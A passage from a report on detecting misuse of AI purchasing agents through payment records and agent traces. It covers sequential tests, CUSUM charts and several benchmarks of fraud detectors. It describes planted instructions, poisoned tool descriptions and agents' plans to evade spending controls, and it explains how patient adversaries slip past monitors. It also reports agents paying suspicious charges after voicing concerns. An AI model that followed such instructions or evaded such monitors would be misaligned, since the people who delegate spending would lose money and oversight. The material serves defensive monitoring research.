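Tree ensembles, such as random forests, can find combinations of indicators that the analyst didn't specify. They build many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the purchase, and average the results. However, they need much more data than logistic regression. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) compared methods on simulated patient data. Logistic regression gave stable results with about 20 to 50 cases of the outcome per variable, while random forests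 were still unstable with more than 200.

If those figures carry over to purchasing, a logistic regression with four indicators would need 80 to 200 confirmed cases of misuse, and a random forest would need more than 800. If misuse occurs in 1 of every 1,000 agent-weeks, a company with 100 agents would take 15 to 38 years to collect enough cases for logistic regression, even if it found every one.

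Companies could pool their confirmed cases of misuse and train a classifier to distinguish them from a modest sample of proper purchases. Misuse would be far more common in the training data than in practice, but the auditor can correct for this. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) divides a classifier's odds by the odds in its training data to get a likelihood ratio. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of misuse and proper weeks gives a new week a 90% probability of misuse. The classifier's odds are 9 to 1 and the training odds were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. If misuse occurs in 1 in 1,000 weeks, the actual probability is about 0.9%.

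Sadhuka and colleagues learned such ratios with logistic regression from a few hundred labelled agent runs. They were predicting whether an agent would reach a wrong answer, which is probably much more common than misuse.

### Dempster–Shafer combination

Some fraud systems use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a source of evidence leave part of its belief uncommitted. One detector might assign 0.7 to fraud, 0.1 to a genuine payment and 0.2 to "don't know", while another assigns 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Dempster's rule multiplies each pair of assignments, one from each detector, discards the pairs that contradict each other, and scales up the rest to total 1. The result is a range from the belief committed to fraud to that belief plus the uncommitted part, here 0.75 to 0.87. Daniel gives this example but reports the range as 0.25 to 0.98, which does not follow from the rule as he states it.

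The range helps distinguish weak evidence from conflicting evidence, but the rule does not solve the problem of shared causes because it also requires independent sources, as *Dynamic Belief Fusion for Object Detection* (2015) notes. The rule can also give strange results when sources disagree. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) cites this objection, associated with the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, among many criticisms. Suppose one detector gives 99% to a stolen credential and 1% to an insider, while another gives 99% to a planted instruction and 1% to an insider. The rule then assigns 100% to an insider, even though each detector gave that explanation only 1%, because it is the only one that both detectors allowed.

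Dempster's rule needs no base rate, which Daniel counts as an advantage, but this looks more like a defect when misuse is rare. Suppose 0.1% of purchases are misuse, and two independent indicators are each right in 10% of the cases they flag. Each flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 111, so by Bayes' theorem a purchase flagged by both has a 92% probability of misuse. If each indicator assigns 0.1 to misuse and 0.9 to proper use, Dempster's rule gives only 1.2%. This is lower than either indicator gave alone, because the rule counts a value below 0.5 as evidence against misuse.

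### Adding up evidence from one purchase to the next

A single week may contain too little evidence, so a monitoring system can carry the total forward. The statistician Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds the logarithm of each new likelihood ratio to a running total and stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the test to AI agents, to check whether their success rate has fallen. With a false-alarm rate *α* and a rate of missed cases *β*, the limits are:

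upper limit (alarm) = ln((1 − *β*) / *α*)

lower limit (no misuse) = ln(*β* / (1 − *α*))

For *α* = 1% and *β* = 10%, the alarm limit is ln 90, or about 4.50, and the lower limit is about −2.29. If each suspicious purchase has a likelihood ratio of 2, it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the total. It then takes seven in a row to reach the alarm limit, because six multiply the odds by only 64 and seven multiply them by 128.

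Each purchase without the indicator lowers the total. If the indicator appears in 40% of a misused agent's purchases and 20% of a proper agent's, a purchase without it has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and subtracts 0.29. Eight of these in a row take the total below the lower limit. Because a misused agent also makes many purchases without the indicator, the test would need about 37 purchases on average to reach a decision about such an agent. According to the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer on average, provided that the purchases are independent and the assumed ratios are correct.

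The test starts from zero, so the auditor has to add the log of the prior odds of misuse to the total. If 1 in 1,000 agents is misused, a total that just reaches the alarm limit of ln 90 gives a misuse probability of about 8%, rather than odds of 90 to 1.

Wald's test also assumes that an agent is either misused from the beginning or not at all. An agent may work properly for months before someone plants an instruction or a technician learns how to exploit it. If the total keeps falling during those months, the agent builds up credit that hides the change. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart prevents this by never letting the total go below zero:

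*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln *L*ₜ)

| Purchases | Total without a floor | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|
| 40 without the indicator | −11.5 | 0 |
| Then 7 with it | −6.7 | 4.9 (alarm) |
| Then 17 more with it | 5.1 (alarm) | Already flagged |

Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, measured this effect in simulated surgical records by comparing CUSUM with a chart that lets a surgeon accumulate credit for good results. With an expected death rate of 10%, six deaths in a row shortly before the hundredth patient put every CUSUM chart over its limit, but only 32% of the other charts. When the death rate was too high from the start, CUSUM was slower in the first 50 patients because no credit had built up for it to remove. Both charts took a long time to detect small changes in rare events. When the rate doubled from 1% to 2%, only 32% of the CUSUM charts were over the limit at the 200th patient.

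A CUSUM chart that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so users choose its limit based on the average time between false alarms. One of Steiner and Woodall's settings gives an average of about 1,300 patients between false alarms. For an agent that places 25 orders a week, a false alarm every 1,300 orders would mean one a year on average.

These tests require a likelihood ratio for each purchase, but the auditor may not know what form the misuse will take. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests averaging the likelihood ratios over several plausible forms. Suppose the auditor keeps one running product for split orders and another for payments to new accounts, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 90. If only one product grows, it has to reach about 180. At a ratio of 2 per purchase, that takes eight purchases, one more than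 if the auditor had known which form to expect. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) similarly averages over possible rates of unsafe outcomes, and bounds the false-alarm rate without assuming that episodes are independent.

The limits may not transfer between agents. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes detectors of declining quality in long dialogues, developed on one language model and applied unchanged to two others. The CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 declining dialogues on one of these and 1 of 18 on the other. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), which used simulated walking robots, CUSUM raised false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift because the normal signal was unsteady. Neither experiment involved payments, but a laboratory that changes its agent's model should not assume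 the old limit still works.

### Which purchases belong in one total?

Keeping a running total requires choosing which purchases to add up together. Each choice makes some misuse easier to find and some harder.

| Unit | Misuse it can reveal | Misuse it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | One amount over the limit | Anything that takes two payments |
| Session | Repeated or split payments in one run | The same split across two runs |
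| Delegation | Overspending under one permission, including by sub-agents | Spending spread over several permissions |
| Agent | A change in one agent's habits | Orders spread over several agents |
| Principal | Orders spread over the principal's agents | Small overcharges to many principals |
| Counterparty | Many orders or small overcharges by one seller | Orders spread over many sellers |

Suppose the laboratory now has four agents, each with a $500 limit per order. The technician who owns the storage box company asks each agent to place one order for boxes in the same week.

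| Agent | Storage box company | Other suppliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | $450 | $380 | $830 |
| Sequencing | $440 | $510 | $950 |
| Imaging | $460 | $290 | $750 |
| Storeroom | $450 | $470 | $920 |
| All agents | $1,800 | $1,650 | $3,450 |

No agent has exceeded its limit or ordered twice from the small supplier, so someone has to add up the second column across all four agents to see that $1,800 has gone to it. The laboratory can do this if its agents share a purchase record. The supplier, which the technician owns, can also do it.

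Zhang and colleagues survey controls that include a cumulative limit in a digital wallet. Such a limit would cap the agents' total spending only if they pay from the same wallet. Srivastava and Paul simulate the principal level but run no detector on it, so their benchmark does not show how well such totals detect misuse.

Pooling everything in the largest unit would also be a mistake. With the ratios used above, a proper purchase subtracts 0.09 from the total on average. If one agent makes seven suspicious purchases in a row and nine others make ten proper purchases each, the misused agent adds 4.9 and the others subtract about 8.2, so the pooled total is negative even though the misused agent's own total would have triggered an alarm. It is better to keep several totals and limit each large one to a narrow set of purchases, such as one supplier's orders across all agents.

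Experiments with language models as detectors show a similar dilution. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, built 26 synthetic attacks, each spread over many sessions. A model that judged each session separately flagged all 26, but only 14 after another model reworded the sessions to look like authorised work. A model that read the complete log flagged 23 before the rewording and 13 after, even though every log was well within the length it could read. After the rewording, the full-log model caught five attacks that the session-by-session model missed, and missed six that the other caught. In those six, one suspicious session had become a small part of a long, mostly ordinary record.

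Passing on only the 50 most suspicious messages worked better, flagging 25 attacks before the rewording and 19 after. Azarafrooz, who works for a security company, cautions that the samples are too small to rank the methods reliably. None of the simulated agents was a purchasing agent, and all the detectors used models from one provider.

### One threshold for the combined score

Every extra indicator or unit is another chance to flag a proper purchase. Srivastava and Paul report that seven detectors together sent 47% of activity to review, although each was set to a false-positive rate of only 10%. Independent false alarms would have produced a figure of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, so the detectors overlapped only slightly more than they would have by chance.

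Tightening each detector separately is a poor solution. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 10%, seven independent detectors could each flag at most 1.5% of proper activity. They would then miss a purchase that scored as fairly suspicious on all seven but extreme on none, which is the kind of case that combining indicators should catch.

Srivastava and Paul instead combine the detectors' results into one score and use synthetic sessions without attacks to set its threshold. With a false-alarm budget of 10%, their method flagged between 6.5% and 7.6% of legitimate sessions in three repetitions. The right budget depends on the cost of a review.

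Checking the same agent repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm, just as adding detectors does. A test with a 5% false-positive rate, applied after each of 20 independent purchases, would flag 64% of properly behaving agents at least once. Sadhuka and colleagues avoid this by recording the highest score from any step of each successful run, then setting the threshold near the top of those scores. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs, and for a rate of 1% it needs at least 299.

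The laboratory's auditor could set the threshold using only proper runs, which are much easier to collect than confirmed misuse. This would control false alarms, but the auditor would not know how much misuse the threshold would catch. Any undetected misuse among the runs assumed to be proper would also raise the threshold.

A combined score can be used to restrict an agent's authority as well as to raise a flag. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that a procurement system respond to a worrying pattern by lowering the agent's spending limit or requiring human review of new suppliers. Such measures suit a 26% probability of misuse better than shutting the agent down.

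### Adversaries who wait

A patient adversary can exploit a weakness in scores based on history. Suppose the laboratory's last ten cases of pipette tips cost between $195 and $205, with an average of $200 and a standard deviation of about $3.30. The supplier then raises the price by $3 with every order, rather than jumping to $260, which the test would catch. The monitoring system compares each price with the ten before it.

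The first increase is about 0.9 standard deviations above the average. The figure rises to about 2.4 over the next few orders, just below the 2.5 threshold from the earlier examples, then falls to 1.8 and stays there. By the twentieth increase, the laboratory is paying $260 and the system hasn't flagged anything, because the higher prices have raised both the average and the standard deviation. Once all ten earlier prices belong to the steady rise, the figure is 1.8 whether the supplier adds $3 or $30 each time.

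Comparing every price with the original ten orders would flag the third increase, at $209. But a fixed baseline goes out of date, and after a year of ordinary inflation it would also flag honest suppliers. It also doesn't help when the problem was there from the start, as with the Forest Service cardholder. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, the decline began at the first turn, before a baseline could be established, and the best detector setting caught only 6.7% of the changes it was meant to find.

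Srivastava and Paul recommend a reference from outside the buyer's own transactions, such as the seller's advertised price. To shift that reference, the seller would have to raise the price for every customer and risk losing some. Srivastava and Paul have not yet tested a detector that uses the history of sellers' prices. The method would miss a seller who openly advertises an excessive price, unless the auditor compares that price with other sellers' prices.

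An insider can lower a running total by adding harmless purchases. With the ratios above, a suspicious order adds 0.69 and a proper one subtracts 0.29, so three proper orders more than cancel one suspicious one. The technician could ask for $450 of boxes from his company and then for three $10 packs of gloves that the laboratory needs anyway. A separate total for each supplier would prevent this, because gloves from the usual supplier would no longer offset the boxes.

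## How well do detectors that read payment records perform?

Two studies from 2026 test detectors on the payment records of AI agents, and their results differ widely. Srivastava and Paul found that their detectors did no better than chance on eight of the twenty attack classes in their benchmark. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection*, reports detection rates above 99% for four of five attack types. Both studies use synthetic payments, and much of the difference comes from which attacks they simulated.

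### How the Agentic Commerce Bench works

Srivastava and Paul started with data from a working payment service, covering 1,068 payments and 1,647 services that agents could buy. They measured typical prices in eight categories of service and other figures, such as the share of payments that fail. A program used these figures to generate every session in the benchmark, so none comes from a real customer. Each session is an ordered series of actions by one agent, and the program planted attacks in some of them.

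The attacks belong to four families. Structural attacks break a fixed rule, such as a spending limit. Evasive attacks use payments that each obey the rules but together form a suspicious pattern, such as structuring. In fraud attacks, a genuine seller takes more than it should. Agent attacks start with the agent itself, for example when it follows a planted instruction.

Each simulated agent has its own spending limit, between 2.5 and 12 times its typical payment. A five-cent payment can exceed one agent's limit and be ordinary for another, so a detector can't succeed by applying one fixed amount to all agents.

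The detector runs seven checks, including comparing prices, examining the agent's past behaviour and searching for duplicate charges. It combines them into one score, with a threshold that sends up to 10% of attack-free training sessions to review. Srivastava and Paul measured the results on separate test sessions. They excluded from the attack results the roughly 16% of attack sessions that also contained an accidental double payment, because the detector could flag the double payment without detecting the attack.

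Most of the results are negative, and a broken test would also produce negative results. To rule out a broken test, Srivastava and Paul checked that a classifier could not recognise any class from irrelevant features such as session length. They also weakened their own detector in steps until it had no signal left, and the benchmark correctly ranked the five versions from strongest to weakest.

### Results for the twenty classes

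The table gives the share of attack sessions that the detector flagged from payment records at the 10% review budget.

| Family | Class | Test sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Payment over the agent's limit | 29 | 90% |
| Structural | Too many payments in a short time | 37 | 11% |
| Structural | Purchase outside the agent's field | 32 | 3% |
| Structural | Payee swapped for another | 35 | 6% |
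| Structural | Replayed payment request | 23 | 96% |
| Structural | Claimed identity differs from the authenticated one | 31 | 100% |
| Evasive | Gradually rising amounts | 26 | 89% |
| Evasive | Structuring | 30 | 53% |
| Evasive | Payments rotated among payees | 27 | 0% |
| Evasive | Purchase disguised as another service | 35 | 6% |
| Fraud | Overcharge | 36 | 3% |
| Fraud | Higher price for this buyer than for others | 34 | 6% |
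| Fraud | Fee for nothing | 37 | 0% |
| Fraud | Charges added step by step | 40 | 43% |
| Fraud | Retries provoked to collect more than once | 28 | 100% |
| Fraud | Cheaper service than the buyer paid for | 25 | 4% |
| Agent | Planted instruction followed | 40 | 5% |
| Agent | Plan to evade a control | 29 | 0% |
| Agent | Action differs from stated intention | 46 | 13% |
| Agent | Poisoned tool description | 26 | 4% |

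The detector also flagged 6.5% of the 1,821 clean test sessions, which contained neither an attack nor an accidental loss. If it flags a class no more often than that, it can't distinguish the class from proper activity. Its detection rate was below 6.5% for eight classes in the first three families. The rate was also below 6.5% for three of the four agent classes when the detector had only payment records, although detectors that also read the agent's reasoning did better on those three.

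Results for the closest benchmark classes suggest that the detector would have about an even chance of flagging the laboratory's split enzyme order, and would probably miss the redirected glove payment and the overpriced pipette tips. The benchmark has no class for cases like the storage boxes, where an insider uses the agent to pay his own company.

Each class has only about thirty test sessions, so the margin of error is up to ±19 percentage points. The true detection rate for structuring could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters, so we can't tell whether structuring is easier to detect than charges added step by step. Srivastava and Paul would need at least 97 sessions per class to reduce the margin to ±10 points.

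The detector flagged 4 of the 37 sessions with too many payments, but a sample this small doesn't show that it can detect them. If it flagged them at the same 6.5% rate as clean sessions, it would still flag at least four about 22% of the time, so this may be a ninth class that it cannot detect. The result fits a warning in FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* that rapid payments no longer indicate risk, though FICO sells fraud-scoring software and has an interest in banks replacing older methods.

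The detector's lowest recall figures are more certain than its middling ones. It missed all 37 sessions with a fee for nothing in return, so its true recall for that class is below about 8% at 95% confidence.

### Why overcharges look like honest prices

The detector misses overcharges partly because honest purchases can also cost more than the quoted price. In the synthetic traffic, 14.6% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quote, 4.8% cost more than 1.45 times, and the largest increase was to 2.1 times. Overcharges range from 1.15 to 1.70 times the quote. Srivastava and Paul made the two ranges overlap on purpose, because otherwise a threshold between them would catch every overcharge and make the test uninformative.

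At the 10% budget, the price check passes any charge up to 1.45 times the quoted price. The laboratory's supplier charged $260 for tips listed at $200, which is 1.3 times the price, so the order would pass, as would any charge up to $290. Lowering the cutoff to 1.15 would catch every overcharge in the simulation, but in 1,000 purchases with ten overcharges, it would also flag about 145 honest purchases.

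The cutoff does not fully explain a recall of 3%. If the overcharges were spread evenly between 1.15 and 1.70, about 45% of them would exceed 1.45. Either most of them lie near the bottom of the range, or a high price alone adds too little to the combined score to cause a flag. Giving the price check more weight would help only in the second case.

Legitimate prices also vary more in some markets than in others. The benchmark imitates online services that typically charge between half a cent and two cents, and an agent there may see a different price at each request. The price of the laboratory's tips normally varies by a few dollars a case, so comparing the $260 charge with earlier orders would expose it.

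A published price list gives an even firmer reference. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave twelve AI models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models accepted a quote above the listed price in 60 of 343 encounters, or 17%. The experiment was designed so that any charge above the list price was wrong, which meant that comparing the two prices was enough to identify it. The study tested the buyers, not a fraud detector, but its results suggest that a stable list price may improve a detector more than a better statistical method would.

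Detectors may also miss some structural attacks because they have nothing to compare the payment against. To recognise a swapped payee, a detector needs to know which account the seller normally uses. Srivastava and Paul place that information at the counterparty level, which their detectors use only in part. An unfamiliar account is weak evidence by itself when the agent often buys from new sellers.

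### Perfect scores that only confirm a rule

The detector scored 100% on two classes, but neither result shows that it can recognise difficult cases. For identity mismatches, it compares the buyer's claimed identity with the one the payment system authenticated. These always match in clean traffic and never match in the attack, so the score shows only that the check is in place. An outsider with the laboratory agent's stolen credential could authenticate as the agent and pass the check.

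The other perfect score comes from the duplicate-charge check, which catches every seller who provokes retries to collect more than once. But it also flags 410 of 411 sessions in which the agent paid twice by accident, so it detects double payments without showing their cause. That is still useful to the laboratory, which wants its money back either way, but the auditor would need other evidence before accusing the seller.

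Chen and colleagues found that how often agents pay twice depends heavily on the model. When a dishonest seller asked again for money the agent had already paid, the twelve models paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of its requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. If the laboratory replaced one of these models with the other, the base rate of double payments would change, and a detector's precision would change with it, even if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

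The high scores for detecting spending over a limit, replayed requests and gradually rising amounts are more informative, because Srivastava and Paul fitted the thresholds to each agent's own spending and clean traffic can also cross them.

### What a larger review budget buys

Recall is 26% at a 1% review budget, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. The increase at the 20% budget probably comes partly from overcharges, because Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more of them would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

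Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions contain an attack. Raising the allowed false-alarm rate from 10% to 20% could send 990 more attack-free sessions to review and catch 25 more attacks, or about 40 more false alarms for each additional attack caught.

The 44% is higher than the results by class imply. The detector flagged about 35% of the attack sessions across the first three families, and the share is lower still with the agent family included. Srivastava and Paul may have pooled a different set of attacks when they compared budgets, so the changes in detection rate between budgets are more informative than the rates themselves.

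They also set a stricter threshold for blocking payments, meant to stop no more than 1% of clean sessions. In three independent repetitions it stopped 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5%. The detector produces only a limited number of scores, and many clean sessions share the highest one, so a cutoff that kept strictly below 1% would have blocked nothing. A laboratory that lets a detector stop payments automatically should therefore measure how many proper purchases it blocks, even if the vendor promises a particular rate.

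### A card-fraud detector with simulated agents

Ogunsusi's system is called the Autonomous Commerce Agent Guard System (ACAGS). He started with about 1.3 million synthetic card transactions, of which 7,506 (0.58%) are fraudulent. These transactions simulate purchases by human cardholders, so he added 1,422 simulated agents and gave each an identity, a trust score, a spending limit and a permitted scope. He then simulated 12,317 attack payments of five types.

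He first compared four classifiers on the card transactions. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors, had the best balance, catching 95% of the fraud with a precision of 67%. LightGBM, another tree-based method, caught 98%, but its precision was only 41%.

Ogunsusi then ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes groups of features to see how much each contributes. He measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *r*:

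*F*₁ = 2*Pr* / (*P* + *r*)

The average F1 score over ten runs was 0.52 with basic transaction features. Adding the customer's past behaviour, such as usual spending and the time since the last purchase, raised it to 0.67. Also adding features that describe the agent raised it only to 0.69. But the agent features came from the simulation, so we may learn little about real agents from this small gain.

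All three scores are below the 0.79 that XGBoost achieved in the first comparison. The two experiments probably differ in more than their features, so the gains within the ablation are more reliable than the absolute scores.

The detector uses human habits, which is another reason for caution. Fraud in the card data is more common late at night, so night-time activity was among the features that influenced the detector, but it reveals little about an agent.

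### How payments with a fraud label passed

ACAGS combines the classifier's estimate with fixed rules about the agent's identity, limit and scope to approve a payment, reject it or send it to a person for review. The rules rejected every simulated payment outside the agent's scope and every misuse of delegated spending authority, which Ogunsusi calls malicious delegation. The system also detected 99.77% of abnormal agent behaviour and 99.73% of impersonation. For compromised agents, which are legitimate agents that an attacker manipulates or takes over, the detection rate was only 72.27%, and the system approved 27.29% of their payments.

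Ogunsusi also reports that, across all 259,335 test payments, the system sent 1.03% of legitimate payments to review or rejection but approved 34.91% of fraudulent ones. The share of missed fraud was only 5% in the first classifier comparison, so the final policy must have flagged payments less readily.

The 34.91% miss rate can't describe the agent attacks alone. The system stopped more than 72% of every type of attack, so it must have missed less than 28% of them overall. Based on the published percentages, Ogunsusi seems to have counted about 1,500 payments as fraudulent, which is the number of ordinary card frauds expected in a test set of this size.

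If the simulated attacks are spread evenly through the data, the test set also contains about 2,460 of them. At least 900 of these would then count as legitimate payments in the overall results. Some of the 1.03% of "legitimate" payments that the system stopped may therefore be attacks, so its real false alarm rate may be lower. The 34.91% mainly measures missed card fraud, so it is weak evidence about misuse by agents.

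The system stopped 65% of the fraud cases, which accounted for 83% of the fraudulent value. Based on the same count of about 1,500, the frauds it approved averaged roughly $270, compared with $690 for those it stopped. All of the laboratory's examples except the $620 glove order are below $500, so a system that finds mainly large frauds would be a poor match for an agent with a low spending limit.

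The published counts also contain a small error. The four cells for the XGBoost results add up to 261,186 payments, 1,851 more than the test set contains. The error hardly changes the recall, but is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

### Why the two studies disagree

The categories in the two studies don't correspond exactly, but some are close enough to compare.

| Conduct | Srivastava and Paul, payment records | Ogunsusi |
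|---|---|---|
| Breach of spending authority | 90% (over the limit) | 100% (malicious delegation) |
| Purchase outside the permitted field | 3% | 100% |
| False identity | 100% | 99.73% |
| Legitimate agent under outside influence | 5% (planted instruction) | 72.27% (compromised agent) |
| Genuine seller overcharges | 3% | Not tested |

Across the studies, a detector can find a payment that breaches a limit or uses a false identity when it has a rule to compare the payment with. ACAGS scores 100% on scope violations because each simulated agent's record lists its permitted scope, and a rule rejects anything outside it. The simulation and the detector define a scope violation the same way, so the result mostly confirms that the rule works as written.

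Srivastava and Paul's detectors found only 3% of purchases outside the agent's field, probably because they did not check the authority behind each purchase. The benchmark simulates the principal level but has no detector for it. This is a strong reason for the laboratory to write down the permitted categories in a form that software can check. If a manager only types "consumables" into a settings page, the detector has much less to check purchases against.

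The benchmark also contains conduct that no written limit forbids. A genuine supplier's $260 charge is below the laboratory's $500 limit and would pass a check of the agent's identity or scope. A detector can therefore score perfectly on rule violations and still miss almost all overcharges.

The difference for manipulated agents is harder to explain. Ogunsusi's classifier could use the amount, the time and the customer's history, and his simulated takeovers may look more unusual than the benchmark's planted instructions. Srivastava and Paul required the suspicious feature in each class to overlap with clean traffic, whereas Ogunsusi reports no such check. Neither result is a good estimate of how often a real attacker would escape detection.

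### Who made the simulations

Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, which builds payment tools for agents. They tested their own detector and wrote both the attacks and the checks. They reported eight undetected classes, which does little to promote the existing product but supports the case for further work on the problem. The code and data are public, so anyone can rerun the benchmark. The researchers did not release the tool that adapts its attacks to a particular detector, so the published attacks do not change when a detector catches them.

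The source data also came mostly from one of the payment service's six agents. To avoid copying that customer's shopping habits, Srivastava and Paul compared their synthetic prices with the service's catalogue rather than actual purchases. The worst mismatch was still a factor of 1.8. The rates of failed payments come from those six agents, and other agents may fail and retry much less often.

Ogunsusi manages credit and fraud risk at American Express, a card issuer that would benefit from confidence in agent payments. The card transactions he used come from a public synthetic dataset, so the fraud labels did not come from American Express. He says the results are not evidence of how the system would perform on real agent payments, and that it still needs to be tested on them.

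### The lack of results from real payments

No published study appears to have measured, in a way outsiders can check, how much misuse a detector finds in agents' real payments. Researchers have plenty of real payments to examine, especially those made through x402, but nobody has reliable labels showing which ones were misuse.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on one blockchain over 280 days to find out how many came from real demand. An operator can make a service look popular by paying itself, which costs almost nothing. They found that several usual signs of fake activity no longer work, because real agents are also automated, often pay identical small amounts for the same service, and may all receive their money from one company's account.

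Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money reached anyone outside the group of accounts linked to the payer. In 21% of payments, the payer paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. In another 64%, the money stayed within a linked group that was not fully closed. The remaining 15% went to someone outside any identified group, though some of those recipients may have hidden links to the payer.

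A detector that learned its baseline for normal behaviour from all these payments would mostly learn how operators move money among linked accounts. An operator who moves money between its own accounts isn't necessarily misusing anyone's authority, and these results don't measure recall. The test would also miss the storage boxes, because the laboratory's money does reach an outside company.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, analysed 119 million x402 transactions on two blockchains. They looked for signs of risk but did not count attacks, because they had no confirmed cases to compare with. They also tested 15 facilitators, the companies that verify and settle these payments for sellers. Every facilitator broke at least one of eight security rules, and all eight rules were broken at least once, including the rule against reporting success when a payment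 has not met the required conditions. A detector therefore can't assume that every "paid" entry is true.

The closest thing to a result on real payments is a claim by Srivastava and Paul's employer. Gordon's *acb-guard-session-graph-rf*, which describes a detector released for an earlier version of the benchmark, reports an 81% catch rate on real sessions from the company's service. It doesn't explain how Gordon knew which sessions were attacks or how many there were. If someone planted the attacks, or another detector labelled the sessions, the 81% figure wouldn't measure how well the detector finds fraud that customers suffered.

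The same description shows how much a score depends on the choice of attacks. On the earlier version, with 15 attack scenarios, this detector had an F1 score of 0.64 and Gordon's full system scored 0.93. In one scenario, an agent looks up 15 services before making a single payment, while clean sessions average about one lookup per payment. That is easy to detect in the simulation, but a real agent that compares 15 suppliers before buying may be doing what its principal wants.

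Chen and colleagues come closer to a workable test. Their agents made real payments in a digital currency worth a dollar a unit, and the researchers knew which charges were improper because they had set the traps themselves. A detector's findings on such records could be scored against the known answers. However, the sellers were simulated and all received money in the same wallet, so a detector could not tell an honest seller from a dishonest one using the blockchain record alone. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which develops the benchmark and runs the gateway through which they accessed the twelve AI models. An independent group would have to repeat the exercise with separate sellers before a laboratory could rely on the result.

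## What does the record of the agent's own steps add?

Srivastava and Paul's detector, given only payment records, flagged 5% of the planted instructions in their synthetic benchmark and none of the plans to evade a control. Both begin before any money moves, so an auditor has to look for them in the agent's trace. A trace contains much more evidence than a payment record, but it includes the agent's own account of its behaviour, which may be wrong, and private text from the people who use the agent.

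### Evidence that exists only in the trace

The text an agent read before paying may explain the payment. In the redirected glove purchase, the trace contains the product page with the planted sentence, followed by a payment to the account that sentence named. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) found in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that product descriptions can steer an agent into a purchase that passes every check in AP2 but no longer matches the user's request. The signed records of such a purchase look proper, so the auditor also needs the product description.

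A trace can also contain the alternatives an agent rejected. Suppose the agent found suitable storage boxes for $180 at the laboratory's usual supplier, then rejected them because the technician told it to use his company. The payment record would show only the $450 order. A trace can also clear an agent, for example by showing that the cheaper boxes were out of stock.

An agent's stated plan can show why it made a pattern of payments. Two $450 enzyme orders may be separate because the supplier has two warehouses. That innocent explanation is much less likely if the trace contains the sentence "I'll place two orders because the limit is $500".

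A payment looks the same whether or not the agent skipped a required step, but the trace can show whether it did. For example, if the manager's instructions require the agent to ask before it pays a new supplier, an auditor can look in the trace for the question and the manager's answer. This check doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning, because both messages are recorded events.

A trace sometimes shows that an agent noticed a problem and paid anyway. *ScamWorld* (2026) tests web agents in a simulated environment with fraudulent sites. After raising a concern, agents went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment episodes (23%), compared with 3 of 360 episodes involving credentials, card details or wallet access. Of the 354 deceived agents that had voiced a concern, 317 cited the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval of an unexpected fee.

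An auditor can search for this pattern automatically. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a check that flags cases where an agent's reasoning mentions a risk and the agent then takes a forbidden action. The check relies on a fixed list of phrases, so it misses concerns worded differently, and it works only with models that expose their reasoning.

### Four judges of reasoning text

Srivastava and Paul tested four automated judges on the agents' stated reasoning. The first searches for keywords typical of prompt injection. The second is garak, an NVIDIA security scanner, which they set to look for jailbreaks (text meant to make a model ignore its rules). The third is a pattern judge they wrote themselves, which looks for wording based on how x402 payments work. The fourth is a language model that answers a set of questions about each text.

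| Judge | Planted instruction | Plan to evade a control | Action differs from intention | Poisoned tool description | Average recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| garak | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pattern judge | 14% | 34% | 19% | 13% | 20% | 0% |
| Language model | 25% | 53% | 5% | 22% | 26% | 13.3% |

The researchers tested garak on three control sentences because its score of zero could have come from a setup error. It correctly passed an ordinary sentence and flagged a well-known jailbreak, but it also passed a plan to split a payment into three to stay under a limit. That plan doesn't try to override the model's rules, which is what a jailbreak scanner is built to detect. The language-model judge scored the splitting plan at 0.95 and the jailbreak at zero. A laboratory that already runs a security scanner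 on its agent might therefore miss purchasing misuse.

The pattern judge's clean record warrants some caution because the same people wrote both its patterns and the test's legitimate reasoning. They also tried it on 80 legitimate texts from a model that had never seen the patterns, and it flagged none. That puts its false-positive rate below about 3.8% at 95% confidence.

The difference in false alarms matters more than the six-point difference in recall. If 1% of runs contain misuse and the judges perform as they did in the test, about 2% of the language model's flags would be correct. About 5% of the pattern judge's flags would be correct if its false-positive rate is at the 3.8% upper limit, and more if the rate is lower.

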